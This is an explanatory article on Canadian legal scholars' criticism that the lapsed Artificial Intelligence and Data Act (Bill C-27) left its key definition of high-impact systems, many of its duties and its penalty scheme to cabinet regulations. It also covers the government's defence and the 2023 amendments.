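# Criticism of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for leaving its substance to regulations

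## What the bill fixed and what it left to regulations

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a bill to regulate AI systems in Canada's private sector. The federal government tabled it in June 2022, and it lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. Canadian legal scholars objected that the bill left its central definition, most details of the duties it imposed and much of its penalty scheme to regulations, so Parliament would vote on an outline that the executive would fill in later.

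The objection depends on the difference between a statute and a regulation. A statute, or Act, begins as a bill, which must pass both the House of Commons and the Senate and then receive royal assent. A regulation is equally binding law, but Parliament does not make it. According to a guide from the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the federal cabinet, Parliament delegates the power to make regulations to someone else, such as the Governor in Council, a minister or an agency, and an Act must confer that power expressly. The Governor in Council is the cabinet acting through the Governor General, and it makes most of the important federal regulations. Some delegation is ordinary in any regulatory statute. The dispute over AIDA was about how much the bill delegated and which matters it left to regulations.

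### The life of Bill C-27

AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, which François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced on 16 June 2022. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a guide for the Library of Parliament, describes the other parts as a new privacy law for business (Part 1), a tribunal for privacy cases (Part 2) and a provision on entry into force (Part 4). The AI part was new, but the two privacy parts largely repeated an earlier bill, C-11, which had died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

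Second reading, the stage at which the House approves a bill in principle, took six sittings between 4 November 2022 and 24 April 2023. On 24 April the House approved the bill in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112 (Parliament of Canada, 2022). The bill then went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which held 34 meetings on it between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024. During those hearings the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee draft amendments to AIDA, but the House had approved in principle the text of June 2022.

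The committee never sent the bill back to the House, and it never reached the Senate. It died on 6 January 2025, when prorogation ended the session and all unfinished government bills with it. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) blames a series of missed opportunities for delaying the Act until it died. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the government's next privacy bill, C-36, has no AI part. Because AIDA never became law, Cabinet made no regulations under it, and readers can judge the objection only from the bill's clauses.

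### What Parliament would have settled

The bill itself settled a good deal, including what counted as an artificial intelligence system. Clause 2 defined one as a technological system that works at least partly autonomously, processes "data related to human activities" by machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm or "another technique", and generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. The phrase "another technique" made the definition broad, but the reference to human activities narrowed it slightly. Software that predicts ore grades from rock samples, for example, would arguably have fallen outside it.

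Clause 5 defined harm as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to their property or economic loss to them. It set no minimum, and Sookman (2023), a Canadian technology lawyer, objected that even the slightest harm would meet the definition. The bill defined biased output as output that adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and "without justification", on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Output meant to reduce a group's disadvantage did not count.

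A person was "responsible" for a system if, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, they designed or developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation. Clause 3 excluded federal government institutions from AIDA, along with products, services and activities under the direction of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency).

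Clauses 6 to 12 set out the duties. *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Hearn and Young, 2022) compares their original wording with that of the European Union's draft AI law. Three of the duties applied regardless of how risky a system was. Anyone who handled anonymized data in AI work had to set up measures for anonymizing and using it (clause 6). Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was a "high-impact system" (clause 7). Firms had to keep records describing, in general terms, their measures and the reasons for their assessment (clause 10).

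The other four duties applied only to high-impact systems. Those responsible had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (clause 8) and monitor whether the mitigation worked (clause 9). Anyone who made a system available or managed its operation had to publish a plain-language description of it (clause 11). The person responsible had to notify the Minister as soon as feasible if the system's use resulted, or was likely to result, in "material harm" (clause 12).

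The bill also set out the Minister's order powers, in clauses 13 to 18. The Minister could demand a firm's records and, with reasonable grounds to believe the firm had broken the rules, require an audit at its expense. The Minister could also order the firm to act on the audit report and to publish information, except confidential business information. Under clause 17, the Minister could order a firm to stop using a high-impact system or making it available if there were reasonable grounds to believe its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. Sookman noted that this clause did not mention bias and that the bill gave no right of appeal.

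Clause 30 made it an offence to contravene any of clauses 6 to 12 or to obstruct or mislead the Minister. A company convicted on indictment, the procedure for serious cases, faced a fine of up to the greater of $10 million and 3% of its gross global revenue in the previous financial year. On summary conviction, the figures were $5 million and 2%. Due diligence was a defence.

AIDA's two most serious offences were in Part 2, separate from the others. Clause 38 covered possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. Clause 39 covered making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm to a person or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm or damage then happened. It also covered using a system to defraud the public. A company could be fined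 up to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day. Neither clause referred to regulations, so Parliament would have defined both offences in full by passing the bill.

### What the clauses left open

The largest gap was in clause 5, which defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". Clause 36(b) let cabinet set those criteria. The bill gave no example of such a system, no list of sectors and no factor that cabinet had to weigh. In the second-reading debate of 7 March 2023, Green Party MP Elizabeth May complained of tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (transcript at openparliament.ca).

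Four of the seven duties depended on that definition. Without a regulation under 36(b), no system in Canada would have been high-impact, clauses 8, 9, 11 and 12 would have applied to nobody, and the Minister could not have stopped anyone under clause 17. Clause 36 set no deadline and provided only that Cabinet "may" make regulations, so Cabinet could have left the term undefined. It could also have chosen criteria broad enough to cover much of the country's commercial AI.

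The duties also left details to regulations. Six of the seven clauses required firms to act "in accordance with the regulations", and the other, clause 11, required publication at a time and in a manner that regulations might prescribe. Breaching any of these clauses would have been an offence under clause 30, so the regulations would also have determined much of what firms could be punished for. Even the definition of biased output was incomplete, because cabinet could decide what counted as justification.

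Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, reproduce the whole of AIDA with the later amendments worked in. With those amendments taken out again, the powers to make regulations are these:

| Clause | Who makes the regulation | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| 3(3) | Cabinet | Further heads of federal or provincial departments and agencies whose products, services and activities fall outside AIDA |
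| 29(4)(a) | Cabinet | Which contraventions can lead to an administrative penalty |
| 29(4)(b) | Cabinet | Whether each is minor, serious or very serious |
| 29(4)(c) | Cabinet | Procedure and defences |
| 29(4)(d) | Cabinet | Amounts, the factors in setting them, payment and recovery |
| 29(4)(e) | Cabinet | Reviews and appeals |
| 29(4)(f) | Cabinet | Compliance agreements |
| 29(4)(g) | Cabinet | Who runs the penalty scheme |
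| 36(a) | Cabinet | What counts as justification in the definition of biased output |
| 36(b) | Cabinet | The criteria for a high-impact system |
| 36(c) | Cabinet | Measures for anonymized data, mitigation and monitoring |
| 36(d) | Cabinet | How to assess whether a system is high-impact |
| 36(e) | Cabinet | The meaning of material harm |
| 36(f) | Cabinet | Auditors' qualifications |
| 36(g) | Cabinet | Further bodies to which the Minister may pass information |
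| 37(a) | Minister | Record-keeping |
| 37(b) | Minister | Time, manner and content of public descriptions |
| 37(c) | Minister | The notice of material harm |
| 37(d) | Minister | How firms publish what the Minister orders them to publish |

That makes 19 powers, 15 for cabinet and four for the Minister, if each lettered paragraph counts as one and clause 3(3), which has no letters, counts as one more. Counting the sub-items of 29(4)(c) and (d) separately raises the total to 25, and counting only the clauses that confer powers lowers it to four. A witness told a parliamentary committee that AIDA's latest version contained no fewer than 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages, according to French-language evidence published by the Government of Canada, but that figure counts mentions rather than powers. Clauses 29(4) and 36 each open with a general power and then give examples of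 it, so their lists are not exhaustive.

Counting the powers doesn't show how much each one matters. The power in paragraph 36(b) determines whether most of the duties apply to anyone, while the one in 36(g) adds names to a list of agencies. The division of powers between cabinet and the Minister is more informative. Cabinet would have decided whom AIDA covered, what they had to do and the penalties for most breaches, and the Minister would have made the rules on records, notices and publication. (*Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023), a useful guide to these clauses, lists publication under clause 18 among cabinet's powers as well, but 37(d) gives it to the Minister.) In practice, the Minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, would have drafted the rules and enforced them. The Minister could name one of its senior officials as Artificial Intelligence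 and Data Commissioner and delegate any power to that person except the power to make regulations.

Clause 29, on administrative monetary penalties, had the least substance. These are fines that an official or regulator imposes without a criminal prosecution. Parliament would have settled that their purpose was compliance, not punishment, and that the authorities could not pursue the same act as both a violation and an offence. Cabinet would have decided nearly everything else, with no cap on the amount. By contrast, Charland and colleagues report that the privacy law in the same bill capped its administrative penalties at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher.

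Clause 41 would also have let Cabinet choose, by order, the day or days on which AIDA's provisions took effect. Such an order is not a regulation, so it is not among the 19.

### A firm reads the bill

Suppose that a Halifax firm sells software that reads and ranks job applications to employers in every province, and earns $40 million a year. Its lawyer reads the June 2022 text to find out whether AIDA covers the firm, what the firm would have to do, when it would have to report a problem and what penalties it would face for a breach.

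The lawyer can only partly determine how the bill applies. The software uses machine learning on data about people's working lives and makes recommendations, so it is an AI system. The firm designs the software and sells it across provincial borders, so the firm is responsible for it. A rival that sold only within Nova Scotia could argue that it was not responsible for its own software. But most of the burden depends on whether ranking job applicants is high-impact, and the bill refers only to criteria that do not exist yet. A commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG lists employment screening among the possible high-impact systems, which is a reasonable guess to plan on but has no legal force.

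Whether or not the software is high-impact, the firm must assess it and record its reasons, though the lawyer cannot tell by what method. The firm also needs measures for any anonymized applications it uses to train the software. If the software is high-impact, clause 8 applies too. If it ranks women below men with similar records, the firm plainly has a risk of biased output to address, because sex is a prohibited ground. Regulations under 36(c) would determine whether the firm must test every new version or only once a year, and how large a gap may remain. Whether it could defend the gap by showing that the ranking predicts performance at work depends on the meaning of "justification", which 36(a) left to cabinet. The employers may also be responsible, since they arguably manage the software's operation. Clause 8 put the same duty on everyone responsible without dividing the work between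 them.

The lawyer could draft most of the public description at once, because clause 11 listed its main contents: the system's intended use, the kind of recommendations it makes and the mitigation measures. Only the timing and manner of publication and any extra content would have to wait for the Minister's regulations.

The reporting duty is harder to apply. The firm has to notify the Minister "as soon as feasible" once material harm has happened or is likely. An applicant whom the software wrongly screens out may lose wages, and economic loss to an individual counts as harm. But the lawyer cannot say whether it is material harm because, as the law firm Blakes pointed out, the bill did not define the term. One lost job might be enough, or it might take hundreds. Clause 12 also mentioned harm but not biased output, so the firm might have nothing to report if it corrected a biased ranking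 before any employer relied on it.

The lawyer can work out the maximum fine. Three per cent of the firm's $40 million revenue is only $1.2 million, so the higher limit of $10 million applies, which is a quarter of the firm's annual revenue. (The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only above about $333 million in revenue.) The firm would face that fine only if it were prosecuted on indictment and convicted. For a late notice or a missing record, it would more probably face an administrative penalty, and the lawyer cannot say how large the penalty would be, which breaches would attract one, or whether the firm could appeal. The lawyer could give much firmer advice if the firm had knowingly trained its software on stolen applications, since clause 38 defined that offence and clause 40 set the fine, but still could not say when the offence would take effect.

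## The critics' argument and how well it holds

An MP voting on AIDA would have known little more about its reach than the Halifax firm's lawyer did. Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made this objection in the *Canadian Bar Review* in 2023, calling the bill so lacking in substance that it was "almost a regulatory blank cheque". She and other critics added that the Minister would hold too much power, that regulation can be agile without an empty statute, that the missing rules might never be written, and that the government had skipped public consultation. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

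### What MPs could judge

Geist, also a law professor at Ottawa, made the objection to a general audience in April 2023, in reply to an open letter urging Parliament to move quickly. He wrote that AIDA was "severely lacking in detail" and left nearly all the work to a regulation-making process that would take years. On 26 October 2023 he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the government had "raced out a sort of skeleton piece of legislation" (*Evidence, Number 092*, 2023).

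Sookman went further in testimony from late 2023, available on openparliament.ca. He called AIDA "an affront to parliamentary sovereignty" and asked whether the government would next regulate quantum computing or the climate by fiat. He said MPs knew how large the fines could be but not what a firm would have to do to incur one, and he concluded that the bill was unintelligible.

The critics' argument is too strong, because MPs could judge the offences in clauses 38 and 39, the Minister's power to stop a dangerous system and the maximum fines without seeing any regulations. But they could not tell which businesses would carry most of the duties, which was probably what they most needed to know. An MP who wanted AIDA to cover hiring software and one who wanted it confined to medical devices could both have voted for the bill, each expecting cabinet to agree with them.

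Other federal statutes also leave much to regulations, so the amount of delegation doesn't settle whether the critics are right. Sookman himself compared AIDA with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act. That Act had more than 35 regulations under it in early 2023, and its administrative penalties also depend on regulations. But it defines a "danger to human health or safety", and the definition guides what the executive may regulate.

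Firearms law is a harder case for the critics, because cabinet decides by regulation much of what counts as a prohibited gun. According to the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, the regulations have listed guns by make and model for decades, and a 2020 amendment added nine families of guns. But the Criminal Code itself prohibits some types, such as automatic weapons, and forbids cabinet to add any gun that cabinet considers reasonable for hunting or sport. AIDA did not give cabinet a starting list or a limit of that kind.

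### Scrutiny after the vote

The best reply to the blank cheque criticism is that regulations do get scrutiny. Under the Statutory Instruments Act, the Clerk of the Privy Council and the Department of Justice examine a draft regulation before cabinet makes it. They check that the parent Act authorizes it, that it does not use the power in an unusual or unexpected way, and that it does not intrude unduly on existing rights.

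The government then normally publishes the draft in Part I of the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal, with an analysis of the likely costs and benefits. The public usually has at least 30 days to comment, and longer if the rules affect foreign trade. The final regulation appears in Part II. A cabinet directive requires this prepublication, but ministers can grant exemptions, and AIDA itself did not require cabinet to publish drafts. Sookman, who gave 60 days as an example of a comment period, thought such consultation a poor substitute for parliamentary debate and committee hearings. His argument is strongest on amendments, because a committee member can move one and force a vote on it, whereas someone who comments on a draft regulation can only ask the department to change it.

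Parliament's own check comes after regulations are made, when the Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, made up of MPs and senators, reviews them. The committee asks mainly legal questions: whether a regulation is authorized by the Act, respects the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, applies retroactively without authority and is clearly drafted. It can also object that a regulation does something Parliament should have done itself, which is close to the critics' complaint. If it finds a serious fault, it can propose that both Houses order the regulation revoked, although a minister can force a vote on the proposal.

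The scrutiny committee does not judge whether a policy is wise. If cabinet had left hiring software out of the high-impact class, the committee could have complained about unclear wording but would have had little ground to object that the class was too narrow, because clause 36(b) expressly authorized cabinet to set the criteria. A government with a majority in the House could have voted down a revocation anyway.

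An article in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, took a milder view than the critics. It expected the rules to take at least two years after the bill passed, and argued that the democratic debate would have to happen "in earnest" during that time, as the government published its drafts. That debate could well have improved the rules, but the government would have decided which comments to accept, and MPs would already have voted.

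### What the courts allow

None of this would have made AIDA unlawful, and Sookman acknowledged that delegation on this scale was not necessarily unconstitutional. Canadian courts have accepted broad delegation since *Hodge v The Queen* (1883). Hodge, a Toronto tavern keeper, had broken a rule on when customers could play billiards. He argued that the rule was invalid because licence commissioners had made it instead of the Ontario legislature. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that a legislature could leave such rules to a board because it could abolish the board or take back control of the subject at any time.

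In *Hodge*, the judges said that a legislature's attempt to provide for every detail without delegating "might become oppressive, or absolutely fail". Sookman's commentary cites these words as a warning about delegated authority, which is nearly the opposite of what the judges meant.

In *Re Gray* (1918), the Supreme Court of Canada went much further, letting cabinet use its First World War emergency powers to cancel exemptions from conscription that Parliament had written into a statute. The Chief Justice said that Parliament could not abdicate its functions but could delegate within reasonable limits. No court appears to have struck down a federal statute for exceeding those limits.

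The most recent major test came in 2021, when the Supreme Court upheld the federal carbon pricing law. That law let cabinet decide which provinces the federal price would apply to, and let it change important parts of the scheme. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, finding cabinet's discretion so wide that the law was unconstitutional as written. In the passage that Sookman quotes, she contrasted the executive with legislatures, where contentious law-making takes place with "public awareness, scrutiny, and input". Her reasoning supports AIDA's critics, but a dissent is not binding law.

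The carbon pricing law also required cabinet to consider first how stringent each province's own carbon price was when choosing provinces. AIDA had no equivalent requirement for high-impact systems. A court reviewing the criteria for those systems could have compared them with the purposes in clause 4, which were to set common requirements for trade in AI systems and to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm. Almost any plausible list of criteria would have fitted those purposes. Sookman pointed out that United States law requires an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives delegated power, but the Canadian constitution has no equivalent rule.

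The objection is therefore about legitimacy. The term "parliamentary sovereignty" describes it poorly, because courts allow Parliament to delegate on the grounds that it is sovereign and can take the power back. The better complaint is that elected members should have publicly debated and voted on AIDA's scope, even though the constitution let them leave it to cabinet.

### The Minister's several jobs

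Scassa's other main worry was that the Minister would oversee and enforce AIDA while also supporting the Canadian AI industry. She noted that the Minister's December 2021 mandate letter mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination, innovation and research. The commissioner would have no security of tenure. AIDA also allowed for an advisory committee, but Scassa pointed out that the bill did not say who should sit on it and left the Minister to decide whether to publish its advice.

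Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau argued in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* (April 2023) that the Minister would write the rules and then act as "the de facto judge, jury and executioner". Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of information at the University of Toronto, told MPs on 31 January 2024 that the Minister's regulatory powers conflicted with the job of promoting AI (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 107*, 2024). Two weeks later, Jim Balsillie of the Centre for Digital Rights testified that ISED was also funding AI projects, including those of people who championed the bill (openparliament.ca).

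The phrase "judge, jury and executioner" misdescribes much of the bill. Cabinet would have made most of the regulations, courts would have tried the offences and set the fines, and a firm could have asked the Federal Court to review a ministerial order even without a right of appeal. The phrase is closest to accurate for administrative penalties, because cabinet could have chosen who imposed them and who heard any appeal, and clause 29 did not require either to be independent of the department.

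It is not unusual for one department to write and enforce rules, as Transport Canada does for aviation safety. The critics' stronger argument is that ISED would have had to regulate an industry it also promotes. A witness on 7 December 2023 compared it with nuclear agencies that had both roles, and warned that such an agency would inevitably favour commercial interests (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023). "Inevitably" is too strong, but the risk is real, and the gaps in AIDA made it worse. A department too close to industry can weakly enforce even an Act that sets out which systems it covers. Because AIDA left that to regulations, the department could also have advised cabinet to define the covered systems so narrowly that there was little to enforce.

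A 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, suggests comparing AI laws more by whether law constrains the government's own power over AI than by how heavy the rules look. On this test, AIDA does tolerably well for the Minister's power to stop a system, which had conditions attached, but badly for the high-impact criteria and the administrative penalties.

### Agility without an empty statute

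The preamble to Bill C-27 called for an "agile" regulatory framework, and the case for leaving so much to regulations rested largely on that goal. Scassa argued that the government had confused agile regulation with moving rules from a statute into regulations, which cabinet can change without a new Act. In her view, regulation is agile only when an established regulator has ways to learn from what it sees and adjust.

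Scassa's examples of agile regulation include the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, and the regulator learns which rules work. Britain's Information Commissioner runs one for privacy, and Canada's securities regulators run one for financial technology. Regulators can also issue guidance, endorse technical standards or measure the effects of their own rules. These methods need a regulator with staff and some freedom to act, and AIDA did not create one. Scassa also quoted a World Economic Forum report on agile regulation, which found that a more rigid framework "need not necessarily be a barrier to agility".

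She was blunter at a Canadian Bar Association symposium in November 2023, where she said AIDA had the agility of a body falling off a cliff, making a beautiful arc before it hits the ground (CBA National, *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*).

Her distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer the government's case. Statutes are slow to change, and Geist gave some of the best evidence of this. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Canada's private-sector privacy law required a review every five years, yet Parliament had taken years to act on the first one and had not carried out an effective review since. He said MPs should therefore choose rules they could live with in 2035 or even 2040, which was an argument for taking their time. But if Parliament returns to a technology law only every decade or two, it also has good reason to leave testing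 methods and reporting forms to regulations. It has much less reason to leave out the factors that make a system high-impact, such as how badly it can hurt people and whether they can avoid it, because those change far more slowly than the technology does.

### The anti-spam example

Scassa also warned that key parts of AIDA might never take effect. Her precedent was the private right of action in Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which would let people sue for damages over unlawful messages. Twelve years later, she wrote, it still could not come into force because nobody had drafted the necessary regulations.

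The official record gives a different reason. On 2 June 2017, Cabinet withdrew the 1 July start date it had set for the provisions. The explanatory note in Canada Gazette's *Order in Council Repealing the Coming into Force of the Private Right* (2017) says that businesses were struggling to interpret parts of the law and would face lawsuits while they did so. It adds that Parliament was about to review the law anyway, and it does not mention missing regulations. Associations of retailers, marketers and technology companies had asked for the delay, but some of those consulted replied that the July date represented Parliament's will. The law firm Torys' *CASL Private Right of Action Delayed* (2017) explained that the provisions stayed in the statute without a start date.

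The example does not support Scassa's claim about undrafted regulations, although it does support her wider fear. Cabinet stopped a right that Parliament had already enacted, after lobbying by the businesses it would have exposed to lawsuits. Clause 41 of AIDA would have given cabinet the same control over when the Act took effect. But Parliament had written that right out in full, including who could sue and for what, so a fuller AIDA would have been open to the same treatment. The bill's gaps added a second way to stall, because cabinet could have brought the whole Act into force without setting the high-impact criteria.

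There is no evidence that the government planned to do this. CBA National reported that the government expected to spend at least two years on consultation and study before the regulations were ready, which would have been a long but not indefinite delay.

### Consultation before the bill

Nearly all the critics complained that the government had not consulted the public before tabling AIDA. Scassa said the bill surprised many people, and contrasted it with the privacy law of 2000. That law took its core from a model code that businesses, consumer groups and others had already negotiated. People could read the rules in the privacy bill, and many of those affected had helped write them. AIDA had no such code behind it and left the detail to regulations.

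Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP, replied at the October 2023 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations. The Minister later gave the committee a list of the meetings. Clement went through it and, according to a committee transcript, counted 223 meetings with businesses, including 36 with American technology giants, and nine with Canadian civil society organizations. He found no organizations representing the groups AI is most likely to affect, such as workers, consumers, immigrants and Indigenous peoples. It is hard to call this a public consultation, although the number of meetings doesn't show what anyone learned from them.

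Clement concluded that AIDA lacked democratic legitimacy and that the parliamentary process could not repair it. That conclusion goes too far. Governments often table bills without consulting the public first, and an elected House can make up for much of that lack of consultation by studying and amending a bill. But AIDA gave the House little to study. Geist (2023), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 182*, complained that witnesses also had to choose between discussing privacy and AI, because Bill C-27 covered both and each witness had only a few minutes to speak. He urged the committee "to get it right rather than to get it fast".

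### Critics with different aims

The critics agreed far more about AIDA's flaws than about what should replace it. Clement wanted a stronger law, with bans on the most dangerous systems and protection against harm to whole groups. Sookman feared that AIDA would hold back innovation, and preferred to leave most regulation to existing agencies. A commentary from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, likewise warned that AIDA could stifle the adoption of AI without making the rules clear.

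Scassa, Geist and Balsillie wanted the government to start again, but others would have kept the bill. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a privacy lawyer from Clark Wilson told MPs that regulating high-impact systems was a sound idea, but that Parliament had to review the concept itself rather than leave it to regulations. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute also wanted a clearer definition before the bill passed, but she told the bar association's symposium that the bill's faults should not stop it, CBA National reported.

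These disagreements show why the missing definition of "high-impact" mattered, though they could also be a reason to discount the critics, since no single text would have satisfied them all. At the October 2023 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Geist said he was puzzled that the government now proposed to treat search and social media algorithms as high-impact. Brenda McPhail of McMaster University, on the same panel, said a system recommending what people read could affect their tolerance of others and even an election. "Maybe that should be in, and maybe it should be out," she said, adding that Canadians had not yet had the public conversation they needed to decide. Under the bill that the House had approved in principle, cabinet could have decided whether to include such systems without another vote in Parliament.

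## The government's defence and the 2023 amendments

The government deliberately left much of AIDA to regulations, and it had a reasonable case for doing so. ISED set out most of that case in a companion document to the bill, released on 13 March 2023 (Thompson, 2023, *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*). The critics were not persuaded, and that autumn the Minister proposed rewriting much of the bill.

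### The case for regulations

In the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, ISED gave three reasons for defining high-impact systems by regulation. Regulations could identify the systems more precisely, fit with foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act (then a draft), and change as the technology advanced. The detailed duties would come from wide consultation and international standards. The argument for leaving technical rules to regulation is strong, because a committee of MPs is badly placed to decide how often a firm should test hiring software for bias, or what records a hospital's triage system should keep.

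In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Todd Bailey told the House of Commons science and research committee that Parliament "would always be chasing the technology" if it wrote the rules into the Act. Six months earlier, he said, "we didn't know what ChatGPT was".

ChatGPT is a good test of this argument. It appeared about five months after the government tabled AIDA and was the most important change in the technology since then, but the bill had no clause on general-purpose systems. Cabinet could have covered such systems by regulation under clause 36(b), as Bailey's argument suggests, but the government chose to propose new clauses to Parliament. In its October 2023 outline of the amendments, ISED (2023) accepted that AIDA could already regulate these systems as high-impact, but reported stakeholders' view that they were distinct enough to deserve recognition in the law.

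ISED's other main argument was that waiting would leave people unprotected. It pointed out that a job applicant may never learn that a biased system rejected them, and so may never complain to a human rights commission. Many sensitive uses of AI also had no sector regulator. In April 2023, Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, circulated an open letter pressing MPs to act. The Logic's *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law* counted 78 signatories. They conceded that people could argue for improvements but called the bill "directionally sound". They said regulations and standards would make the law agile, and they urged the parties to adopt AIDA before the summer, according to Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, who ran Mila, was later disappointed by the bill's slow progress, according to infonews.ca's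 *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wishes Canada's AI legislation was further along*.

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry made a similar argument in November 2023, warning that AI systems could otherwise stay unregulated "for many more years" and that expectations would be hard to change once AI was everywhere. Even Geist, replying to the open letter, agreed with the signatories that Canada needed a framework for AI.

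Urgency is a good reason to pass a law soon, but a weaker reason to leave its substance to regulations. ISED's timetable allowed six months for consultation after royal assent, 12 for drafting regulations, three for consultation on the drafts and three more before the first regulations took effect. Nothing in AIDA, including the offences that needed no regulations, would have come into force before 2025. ISED then planned to spend the first years mainly on education and voluntary compliance. Passing the bill in 2023 would not have protected anyone that year, though it would have started this process earlier.

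### A document that bound nobody

The companion document answered some of the questions that the bill left open. It listed seven factors for deciding whether a system was high-impact:

- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights
- how severe the harm could be
- the scale of use
- the harms that had already happened
- whether people could reasonably opt out
- the age of those affected, or imbalances in their social or economic circumstances
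- how well another law already dealt with the risk

ISED also gave examples of systems that interested it, including software that screens job applicants, biometric identification, content recommendation, self-driving systems and medical triage. It explained what might count as "justification" for biased output. A lender's system could consider income even though income often correlates with race and sex, but it could not amplify that correlation or use income as a proxy for either.

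These were sensible answers, and they would have given MPs a much better understanding of the government's plans. But Sookman (2023), in *AIDA Companion Document*, called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that left the fundamental criticisms unanswered. MPs could not amend it, cabinet could depart from it without explanation, and a court would have applied the Act instead. ISED had not yet decided which systems should be high-impact, since it planned to consult on that after royal assent.

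In its March 2023 companion document, for example, ISED named self-driving systems, but the Minister left them out of the list of high-impact uses he proposed that autumn. A carmaker that had relied on the companion document would have prepared for duties that the new list did not impose.

### Seven classes of high-impact system

The Minister told the industry committee on 26 September 2023 that the government was considering amendments, and two days later the committee asked for the drafts. He sent an outline on 3 October and the full text on 28 November. The new definition covered any system with at least one intended use that could reasonably fall within a class in a schedule, which is a list attached to the Act. The schedule had seven classes:

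| Use of the AI system | The Minister's main reason |
|---|---|
| Employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal | AI can repeat past discrimination |
| Deciding whether to serve a person, with what service, at what price or in what order | Service providers have long discriminated, for example by neighbourhood |
| Identifying people from biometric data, except to confirm identity with consent, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind | The data is sensitive and mostly unchangeable, and the systems can be biased |
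| Moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search and social media | These systems influence expression and society as a whole |
| Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Errors can endanger health, but Health Canada already regulates devices |
| Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them | The decisions can affect a person's freedom and rights |
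| Helping police and other peace officers enforce the law | Policing can seriously affect human rights |

The last two classes would have covered companies that sold such systems to courts and police across provincial or national borders, but AIDA would still not have applied to federal institutions.

This list weakens the government's claim that the definition had to wait for regulations, because it fits on one page and ISED had already named several of the classes in March. The Minister explained that there was no international consensus on key concepts when the government tabled AIDA. The lack of consensus is a fair excuse for omitting general-purpose systems but a poor one for omitting hiring, which the EU's draft law also covered.

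In *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, published on 20 December 2023, Sookman objected that the classes were far too broad. The employment class could cover almost any software a personnel department uses, and "services" could mean anything from insurance to online shopping. No class required a risk of harm. The Minister promised in a guide to the amendments that low-risk uses would need little mitigation, but Sookman pointed out that the guide had no legal effect. He also wanted Parliament to deal with online content in a separate law. Scassa, whom he quoted, found the class for courts confusing because it "identifies the context rather than the tools as high impact". She suggested covering tools that determine a person's rights, entitlements or status.

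Sookman is right that the classes were broad, but that is a different complaint from the blank-cheque one. MPs could now read the list, ask why search engines were on it and move to strike them out.

### General-purpose systems and the commissioner

The full text that ISED (2023) supplied in November defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not foreseen. Before first putting such a system on the market, a supplier would have had to:

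- set up measures for the data used in development
- assess the adverse effects of any reasonably foreseeable use
- mitigate the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether the mitigation worked
- build in means of human oversight
- write a plain-language description of the system's abilities, limits and risks
- have a qualified third party check its compliance

Whoever ran the system would also have had to monitor it, supervise it and report serious harm. A separate rule would have required any AI system, high-impact or not, to disclose promptly that it was not a human being if people could reasonably mistake it for one.

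Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video also had to make every effort to ensure that the public could detect the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. According to the guide, nobody yet knew whether watermarking such output was technically feasible. The clause dealt with this uncertainty by setting the required result in the Act and letting cabinet prescribe methods later. This approach answers Bailey's worry about chasing the technology well, and the government could have drafted more of AIDA this way in 2022.

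But the clause on suppliers' duties still depended heavily on regulations. Eight of its nine paragraphs referred to them, and one required any other measure that regulations might prescribe. The duties for high-impact systems included the same catch-all. Cabinet could therefore have added duties that MPs had never seen, and in this respect the delegation was wider than before.

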